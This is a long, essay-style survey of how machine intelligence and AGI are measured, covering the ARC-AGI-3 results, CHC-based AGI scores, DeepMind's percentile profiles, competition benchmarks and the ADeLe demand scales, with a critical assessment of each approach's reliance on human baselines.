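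ARC Prize said the April changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is believable for AI systems that were then scoring below 1%, but it seems too little for people. If the second-best player took 20 actions on a level and the median player took 30, the changes would raise the median player's score on that level from 44% to 100%.

The baseline therefore matters for the most useful figure about ordinary players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI published this in July without specifying the baseline, but it was probably the median, which had been in use for three months. An average of 48% is compatible with a median baseline, since players failed to finish the game in more than half the attempts on the public games.

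### Astra passes the human baseline

Leading models scored below 1% at launch, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% in the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, the more favourable of the two used to test it. At its highest reasoning setting in that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

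ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because it thought even a successful AI would need to explore much more than a person. Systems that search by brute force still need that extra exploration.

Astra's lead over people is partly due to how ARC Prize counts actions. Only moves in the game count, so a model can consider thousands of possibilities before each move without lowering its score. People had about 20 minutes for each game and a $5 bonus for finishing, so they had little reason to limit their moves when pressing a button was the quickest way to learn what it did. Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus bonuses.

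The model's prior knowledge is a bigger gap in the evidence. In 2019 Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more knowledge than it assumes, and every large language model has far more. The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for, but we can't tell from a score whether a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games. The result is good evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game from very little exposure, but it doesn't establish how much relevant knowledge the model started with.

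ARC Prize once wrote that we could declare AGI when a system matched the learning efficiency of humans, but it did not declare AGI in September. It repeated its statement from launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and noted that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 55 grid games are a small sample of those skills. Its position is therefore consistent with its definition, though it may look like moving the goalposts. Gary Marcus made a similar point on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive but thought the key question was how robust the ability would prove outside such tests.

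Scores have since risen further. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the more favourable harness, and that the best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where systems run offline, scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another offline system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The system tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions and keeps files of what it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, so on Chollet's view the designer deserves some of the credit.

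### Whose starting concepts?

The concepts ARC assumes come from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to the theory, people are born expecting the world to contain solid, lasting objects and agents that pursue goals. They are also born with a basic sense of small numbers and space. Other primates seem to share much of this. Chollet accepts that psychologists haven't settled the exact list.

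The bouncing line is easy for us because we immediately see a line, an obstacle and a collision. A system that didn't divide the grid into objects would have to describe the same change cell by cell, which would make the rule long and obscure. But it might easily spot rules that few people would, such as one where each cell's new colour depends on the sum of its neighbours' colour codes.

In principle, Chollet's formula can allow for differences in priors. Suppose a person brings priors of 0.4 to a game and needs 0.2 units of experience, while an unfamiliar system brings no priors and needs 0.6. If they reach the same skill and generalise equally far, the formula gives them the same score, because priors and experience total 0.6 for both. ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience. If actions rise in proportion to experience, the unfamiliar system takes three times as many actions as the person and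 scores (1/3)², or about 11%. On the older puzzles, where the number of examples is fixed, it might score zero.

Testing games on people also excludes from the benchmark any game that baffles nearly all the human testers, even if it would be simple for some other kind of mind. So a low score from a system with very different starting concepts would be weak evidence about how well it learns. This is less of a concern for current language models, because they have absorbed human concepts from human writing.

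Chollet chose this limitation knowingly. He writes that an "anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary", because any measure needs a range of tasks and the human range is the only one we can yet assess properly. He doesn't think human intelligence is universal. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. He adds that we tend not to see intelligence in complex behaviour unlike our own, such as an octopus's camouflage. His argument is a good reason to build human-centred tests first, but we still have no way to recognise an efficient learner whose range barely overlaps with ours.

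### Adaptation without the human yardstick

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited memory and processing power, has to respond in time and must be open to problems that nobody prepared it for. AIXI, which comes top of Legg and Hutter's ranking, would not qualify, because it has unlimited computing power. A program that sorts lists by a procedure that always works would not qualify either. Wang's definition doesn't depend on comparison with humans, but it is more useful for deciding what kind of system counts as intelligent than for measuring how intelligent a system is. A tester would still have to choose the environments and decide what counts as adapting to them.

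Michael Timothy Bennett builds on Wang's idea and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that can decide what to investigate, plan experiments and learn causes from the results. This description suits an unfamiliar mind fairly well, because an experiment can confirm its predictions even if no person would have thought of them. Bennett also argues that a learner should prefer the least specific hypothesis that fits the evidence, not the shortest, since a hypothesis's length depends on the language it is written in. His idea of efficiency includes energy as well as data. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game. Astra's $315 covers much more than electricity, but the gap is so large that people are almost certainly still more energy-efficient.

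In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to give up the term AGI. They argue that humans only seem general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, plays chess badly by the standards of an ordinary computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that a human brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

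Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They acknowledge this is close to Chollet's definition, but reject his view that we should benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence.

They also argue that true generality is impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. As Chollet had already noted, that average treats all problems as equally likely, but in our universe some problems are more likely than others. The theorem therefore counts against a system that is best at everything, but not against one that learns a very wide range of real tasks.

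The proposal also relies on human ability as a reference more than it appears to. A system must still be able to learn to beat people at anything people can do, so an excellent learner that could never master conversation would fail, however well it did at other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open what makes a task outside the human range useful, but a tester would need to know that before choosing one. They also don't specify a unit for speed, and the choice could affect a ranking. Astra, for example, needed about half as many actions as people but cost far more per game.

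## Profiles built on human cognitive abilities

Astra's results on unfamiliar games don't show whether it can remember a conversation from last week or recognise a tune. Some researchers therefore start with a list of human mental abilities, test a system on each one and present the results as a profile. They can take the list from psychologists, who have been grouping human abilities for more than a century.

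### From intelligence tests to an AGI score

The list usually comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts. Psychologists treat each group of tests as a sign of one underlying ability.

CHC arranges abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, and broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, are in the middle. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated things. The psychologist Kevin McGrew listed 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

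*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include McGrew and Gary Marcus, uses CHC theory to score AI systems on a percentage scale. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and describes CHC as the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. It excludes physical abilities such as touch and coordination in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. The remaining ten domains each contribute up to 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

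| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around a fixed appointment | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
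| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the odd one out in a set of pictures | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, with examples, instead of providing a fixed set of questions. A grader can use the best tests available at the time, and should reword questions in case a developer has trained a model on them. This makes the score harder to game than an ordinary benchmark. It also makes the score depend heavily on the grader's judgment, and they accept that different people may arrive at different totals.

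Both models have what researchers call a jagged profile, with abilities far above the human level in some areas and below it in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for only these two models on their project page, so there is no official figure for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. Some of GPT-5's marks are certainly too low for current models. For instance, it received 7% for reasoning, a domain that covers problems like the ARC puzzles, and Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) went through GPT-5's gaps one by one and judged that ordinary engineering could probably close all of them except long-term memory storage, which would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50%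 chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the article, Khoja reports more confidence in that forecast because of newer models.

### What the total hides

Suppose system A reads, reasons, calculates and perceives far better than anyone who has ever lived, but forgets everything when a conversation ends. It gets full marks in nine domains and none for long-term memory storage, so it scores 90%. System B has the same memory problem and barely matches an educated adult in the other nine domains. It also scores 90%, because each domain is worth at most ten points. If A could also navigate by echolocation, its score would stay the same, since none of the ten domains includes that ability.

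This has already happened on a small scale. Khoja and Hiscott note that GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic. But each of those tasks earned it only one point. It was slow at or couldn't do the other seven speed tasks, so it scored 3% for speed, the same as GPT-4.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% but has a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which fits badly with a total that adds the parts up. Multiplying the ten marks would let the weakest one limit the total, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, and the total would show no progress between them.

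The weights are also debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and that other choices could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 44% if long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other domains shared the rest equally, and 63% if storage counted for nothing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC to measure generality but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, so a system that could not sense or move would score 50% even with full marks for everything else.

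Aguilera Briones praises the AGI score because its ten domains are fixed in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing a favourable subset. CHC is also older than the dispute about AGI, so nobody designed it to produce a particular verdict about a machine. But Aguilera Briones points out that this independence doesn't extend to how researchers adapt the tests, weight the results and certify them.

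### DeepMind's percentiles

Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework separates breadth from performance. It is a grid with columns for narrow and general systems and rows for five levels of performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman". A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. The framework did not include a set of tests for deciding where a system belongs.

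In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe how DeepMind would now do the testing. They object that earlier benchmarks, including the AGI score, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They list ten faculties, drawing on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, restraint and switching strategy). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

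The evaluation then has three stages:

1. **Test the system** on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have never seen them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. They should also vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.
2. **Test people** on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be large and demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
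3. **Build the profile** by working out, for each faculty, what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

A system might, for example, be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for metacognition. Burnell and colleagues would expect its weak metacognition to make it struggle with at least some real-world tasks, however good its reasoning. They don't add up the ten figures, which avoids the problem of a system with amnesia scoring 90%. All the profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems.

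They also want each figure to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, because a test may be badly worded or may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant for, and a model can give very different answers when a task is repeated. In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched a benchmark for this last problem, a set of 544 prompts announced by Kelly (2026) in *Humanity's First Exam*. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it checks whether models get simple everyday questions right every time. A system that answers such a question correctly 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

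### Which humans?

The three schemes use different people as the standard. The Levels of AGI grid compares AI systems with skilled adults, and the 2026 framework compares them with adults who finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their standard as "well-educated", but explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in all ten domains, not someone with a college degree. They report no human scores, so we don't know how many graduates would reach 100%, though probably very few would.

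Even with a measured sample, "human level" can be misleading. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, though, and if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in eleven. By the same arithmetic, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would beat only one person in eleven on all ten, and the other ten people would each be better than it in at least one.

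So a system can fall short of this standard and still have a better profile than most people. The standard may suit someone who wants a machine that can replace nearly anyone at nearly any task, but it is too strict for deciding whether a system is about as intelligent as an ordinary person, since most people would fail it.

### Judging what a system does

Burnell and colleagues say their framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. For memory, for example, they ask only how much information a system can keep, for how long and how accurately. They don't separate short-term from long-term memory, because that division describes the human brain and may not apply to a machine.

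Hendrycks and colleagues are more concerned with how a system gets its results. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model with no lasting memory may keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and so appear to remember it. A model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. They think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality.

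A person with a poor memory could still do their job by keeping good notes, so marking a machine down for doing the same seems like mechanistic chauvinism. But Hendrycks and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a long context takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated information. A tester can check for this failure without taking a view on mechanisms, by telling the system something and asking about it three weeks later. If the system can still recall and use the information, that seems enough to count as memory.

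Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. Because such a test looks only at results, the score belongs to the model and its harness together. They acknowledge this difficulty, comparing it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory. Giving people the same tools, as they suggest, makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

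Burnell and colleagues think that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and that these systems will probably turn out to have cognitive processes people lack. Their framework already includes one such process, "text perception", as a separate ability, because language models receive text directly as tokens, whereas people take it in through their eyes, ears or fingertips. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. This sets a human minimum for the ability but does not measure anything a model gains by skipping vision.

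### What the competition produced

Few good tests existed for some of these faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to take part.

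Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In its farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes halfway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of one game on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In the battle games, the player must discover which creatures beat which and notice when the rules reverse.

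Failures like Haiku's are informative because the correct move was simple and the model had already stated the problem. The human comparison is very weak, though, because the five people who tried the games and found them trivial aren't a representative sample of adults. The designer also admits that Turn Bench doesn't closely match any real use and that nobody has shown that its results stay stable when the prompt changes.

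The same designer considered testing metacognition with bets instead of asking a model how confident it is, since its stated confidence may have little to do with how it behaves. For example, a right answer might win $1, a wrong answer lose $3, and declining to answer cost nothing. A player trying to win the most money should answer only when more than 75% sure, so their choices over many questions show how well they know their own limits. This would suit an unfamiliar mind better than an interview, provided that it cares about winning the money.

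*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, which tests planning by asking models to assign employees to shifts. A conventional program calculates the best possible schedule, and each model's answer is scored against it from 0 to 100. The average score across all the models tested was 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill.

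| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 was well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on medium problems and well behind on large ones, so a single score for planning would depend on the mix of problem sizes. The large problems also probably measure more than planning, because a model has to write out thousands of assignments without losing track and could fail at that even if it had found a good plan.

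### When a human test measures something else

The shift schedules illustrate the most serious objection to these profiles, which is that a test that isolates one ability in people may not isolate it in a model. If it doesn't, the test lacks construct validity for the model.

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test, the examinee sees a grid of patterns with one missing and picks the piece that completes it. Most people see the patterns without effort, so their scores mainly reflect reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given descriptions in words instead, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Similarly, when an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, the models' performance dropped sharply.

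Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the weakness is probably in perception. The enlarged puzzles support this, but the descriptions are weaker evidence, because whoever writes "a striped triangle, then a striped square" has already done part of the solver's job by deciding which features matter.

If they are right, equal weights don't give the ten domains equal influence. GPT-5 lost ten points in visual and auditory processing. In working memory, it got full marks for text but lost six points on tasks with images or sound. It also lost points on visual puzzles in the reasoning domain and on speed tasks that needed sight or hearing. One weakness therefore lowered its score in at least four or five domains. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the abilities depend on one another and that many tasks test several at once. This overlap distorts scores less in people, whose abilities are rarely so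 uneven.

A deeper problem is that CHC's groups come from the way scores vary among people. The groups let a psychologist infer a good deal about a person's other abilities from a few tests. A student who gets full marks in calculus, for example, can almost certainly remember yesterday's lesson. GPT-5 shows that this inference fails for machines. Researchers could look for groups of abilities in the scores of many models, but those groups might be quite different from the human ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work showing that models' scores on various tasks rise together as the computing power used to train them increases. This may explain a general factor in machines without making it the same thing as general intelligence in people.

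In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) raises a different complaint, that CHC tends to marginalise abilities that are harder to quantify, including metacognition, theory of mind (working out what others know or want) and empathy. The AGI score does include theory of mind, but gives it only 2%, and GPT-5 got both points. In one question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a shop, and the model must say whether she is likely to know that they are mouldy. Metacognition has no item of its own. The 4% for not making things up covers some of it, because a model that can detect its own uncertainty can decline to answer, but GPT-5 got none of those four points. Brensing is therefore largely right that these abilities receive little weight, but would be wrong to claim that the score ignores them.

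DeepMind's framework gives metacognition and social cognition the same standing as reasoning, but these were two of the five faculties for which DeepMind needed a competition to develop ways of measuring them.

### Why start from people at all?

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues argue more modestly that decades of experiments on people provide a better-tested list than anyone could make up for machines. They call their taxonomy a starting point and expect to revise it. They also argue that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some things most people can, but say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

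These are good reasons to use a list of human abilities to find out what a system lacks compared with people. Judging results rather than mechanisms also removes one kind of bias, since a machine can earn full marks by a method no person uses. But it doesn't remove the bias in choosing what to test. A system with strange but powerful abilities could score poorly on every line of the profile, and a reader couldn't tell it from a system that was simply weak.

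Percentiles also can't distinguish between two systems that outperform everyone in the sample, even if one is a hundred times better than the other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which looks ahead to artificial superintelligence, identifies designing general tests that don't saturate at the human level as a major open problem. To compare systems above that level, testers need a measure that doesn't depend on human scores. They could use the best possible schedule in the shift-planning test, or the demands of the task itself, which a set of scales called ADeLe is meant to rate.

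## Scales built from what tasks demand

A percentile depends on who else took the test, and a percentage score depends on which questions the test contained. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is designed to avoid both problems by rating each question before anyone looks at the answers. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated 16,108 questions for how much they demand of various abilities, then estimated how much of each demand a model could meet. The team included José Hernández-Orallo, who had co-designed the anytime test.

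### Rating the questions

Each of ADeLe's 18 scales has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example tasks per level. On the attention scale, spotting one blue car among red ones is level 1, and watching four video feeds of an airport for brief exchanges between passengers is level 5.

Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. Zhou and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint that the remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover what can make a question harder without demanding more ability. An atypical question is one that is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Volume is the time a competent person would need to answer the question. Ten easy sums in one question leave more room for error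 than a single sum but take no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to get the answer by luck.

The same question can rate high on one scale and zero on another. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes away, Anne moves it to a box, and the examinee must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

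Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one and little of the other. Unlike Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, this rule doesn't rely on which abilities correlate in people.

An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did almost all the rating. The study needed 289,944 ratings, and human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. As a check, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each question, and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them scored 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. All five were members of the research team, though, so we don't know how outsiders would have applied the rubrics. GPT-4o also gave some odd ratings, such as a 4 for knowledge of applied science on a question about the results of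 fertilisation, which the people rated 0.

### From ratings to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues took questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models: six from OpenAI, ranging from the early Babbage-002 to o1; five of Meta's Llama models; and four small DeepSeek models trained to reason at length. Babbage-002 got 10% of the questions right and o1 got 84%. All 15 are now well behind the leading models.

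For each model and each scale, the method has four steps:

1. **Select questions** at one level of the scale, such as level 3 for logical reasoning, leaving out any that rate higher than 3 on another scale. Otherwise a model might fail a logic puzzle only because it didn't know enough chemistry.
2. **Calculate the success rate** on those questions.
3. **Repeat this for the other levels** and fit an S-shaped curve through the results, with success falling as demand rises.
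4. **Find the level where the curve crosses 50%.** This is the model's ability score. (Strictly, the score is the area under the curve, which is usually almost the same number.)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three logic puzzles have demands of 2, 3 and 5, and a system tries each of them 100 times. It solves the easiest 90 times, the middle one 75 times and the hardest 25 times. All three results fit this curve:

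Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 3^(demand − ability)), with an ability of 4

At a demand of 2, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1/9), or 90%. This system should have a 50% chance of solving a new logic puzzle with a demand of 4. If the puzzle also needed level 5 knowledge of the law, and the system's ability there was only 2, the formula would give it less than a 4% chance of handling the legal part. We would then expect it to fail, even though it might well have managed the logic. In the study, each model answered each question once, and the success rates came from many different questions at the same level.

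An ability score should change much less than a percentage does when the mix of questions changes. The largest Llama model got 62% of the selected natural-science questions right, and its ability score for natural science was 4.3. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest of those questions 500 times each, the percentage would fall below 40%. The success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so the ability score would still be 4.3.

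### How well the scores predict

Zhou and colleagues use all 19 ratings at once to predict whether a model will succeed on a particular question. They train a random forest, a standard method in which many decision trees vote, on the model's results so far. They measure the accuracy of the forest's predictions with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right was given better odds than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

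On new questions from familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings scored about 0.84. A Llama model trained to predict success directly from each question's wording, which needs far more computation, scored about the same. On tasks that neither had seen in training, the ratings-based predictor did slightly better, at 0.81 against 0.79, while a simpler predictor based on average word meanings scored 0.74. When the researchers held back entire benchmarks, the ratings-based predictor still scored 0.75, and the other two fell much further. Its predicted probabilities were also close to actual success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point for familiar tasks and four for new benchmarks.

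In the supplement to the paper, Zhou and colleagues report how much simpler sets of ratings could do:

| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

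The last row weakens the case for ADeLe a little, because asking GPT-4o only how difficult a task is recovers much of the predictive power. The full set of scales adds only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. For o1, the strongest model in the study, a version of the full predictor trained on all 15 models scored 0.67 on new benchmarks, no better than the single rating. The detailed ratings are more useful for explaining a failure, because no one can tell from a difficulty rating of 4 out of 5 whether the model lacked logic or legal knowledge.

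Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" for the method on new tasks. That number seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks for GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15 models. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of predictions are right. Still, other researchers have found the ratings useful enough to adopt. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers.

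### What the benchmarks were measuring

The ratings also show what a benchmark tests, which may differ from what it claims to measure. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. A benchmark's questions should have an average demand of at least 2 and a reasonable spread (a standard deviation of at least 1) on the ability it claims to measure. Their average demand should be below 2 on every other scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

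| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | Scales on which its questions met the first condition |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge and calculation | Attention |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning and abstraction, but also attention and picking out relevant information |

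A model could do badly on MedCalcBench because it overlooked a detail in a patient's notes, and a hospital might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the calculation.

The conditions are strict, which makes the overall result look worse than it is. A set of problems that all needed level 4 reasoning would fail for lack of spread, although it would be a good test of whether a system can reason at level 4. Hard problems also tend to involve several demands at once, and in these benchmarks the ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with two other scales. But the mismatches in the table don't depend on the exact cutoffs the researchers chose.

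These scales also help with the argument about whether language models can reason. One DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH, which consists of olympiad problems. People have cited results like these on both sides of the argument. The model's ability on the three reasoning scales was between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands 2 or less on those scales, while the hard olympiad problems demand about 4 and sometimes 5, so both results are what we would expect from a model that can reason up to a certain level. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a science test. A low score there may have little to do with reasoning, because GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier half of OlymMATH but a lot of specialist knowledge.

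### Finding the dimensions in the results

With ADeLe, people decide in advance which abilities to look for. Researchers can instead look for patterns in a large table of which systems got which questions right.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every examinee at the same time. A common version uses this formula:

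Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong examinees from weak ones. The curve is the same kind as ADeLe's, but nobody has to judge what makes a question hard. A question counts as difficult if examinees who do well on other questions tend to get it wrong. This is an advantage when testing an unfamiliar kind of mind. If the examinees were all computers, multiplying two ten-digit numbers would be rated very easy, however hard people find it.

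However, the estimates depend on who took the test. Zhou and colleagues point out that every estimate may change when the group of examinees changes. This matters more for AI than for people because new models arrive every few months. Standard versions also can't predict success on a question that no one has tried, whereas ADeLe needs only the question's ratings to do so.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to entire benchmarks. It gives each model one capability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Models tested on several benchmarks link the old, easy ones to the new, hard ones, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, without using human scores. Its formula allows only one ability per model, so it would produce a single score whether or not models have a single general ability. Evidence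 for a general ability would come from how closely one number per model reproduces all the separate benchmark scores.

Factor analysis, the method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, does not settle how many abilities there are. Zhou and colleagues describe two studies that applied it to language models' benchmark scores and reached different conclusions. In 2023 Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac, in a 2024 paper, found one general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the studies used different samples of models.

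### General ability or similar training?

A general factor means that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, but it doesn't explain why. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older. Models similarly differ in size and amount of training, so their scores in history, law and programming could rise together even if they had learned each subject separately. Ilić and Gignac raise this doubt in their paper's title, asking whether their results indicate artificial general intelligence "or achievement". Models also aren't independent of one another the way people in a psychological study are. Zhou and colleagues' 15 models come from only three developers, and the four from DeepSeek all learned from the same larger model.

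A factor can come from training and still be a general ability. Perhaps more training gives a model a skill it uses everywhere, such as breaking a problem into steps. A researcher could check this by training a model further in one field and testing it in unrelated ones. If the model had learned each subject separately, its scores in those other fields should hardly change. Comparing models with the same amount of training would also help.

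ADeLe's results suggest that models vary in at least two ways. Scores on the knowledge scales mostly rose with model size. Training to reason at length raised scores for logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds, even in a fairly small model. A study of models trained in much the same way could easily have missed this distinction and found a single factor. It is therefore risky to generalise from any one factor analysis to machine intelligence as a whole.

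### How much of the human yardstick is left?

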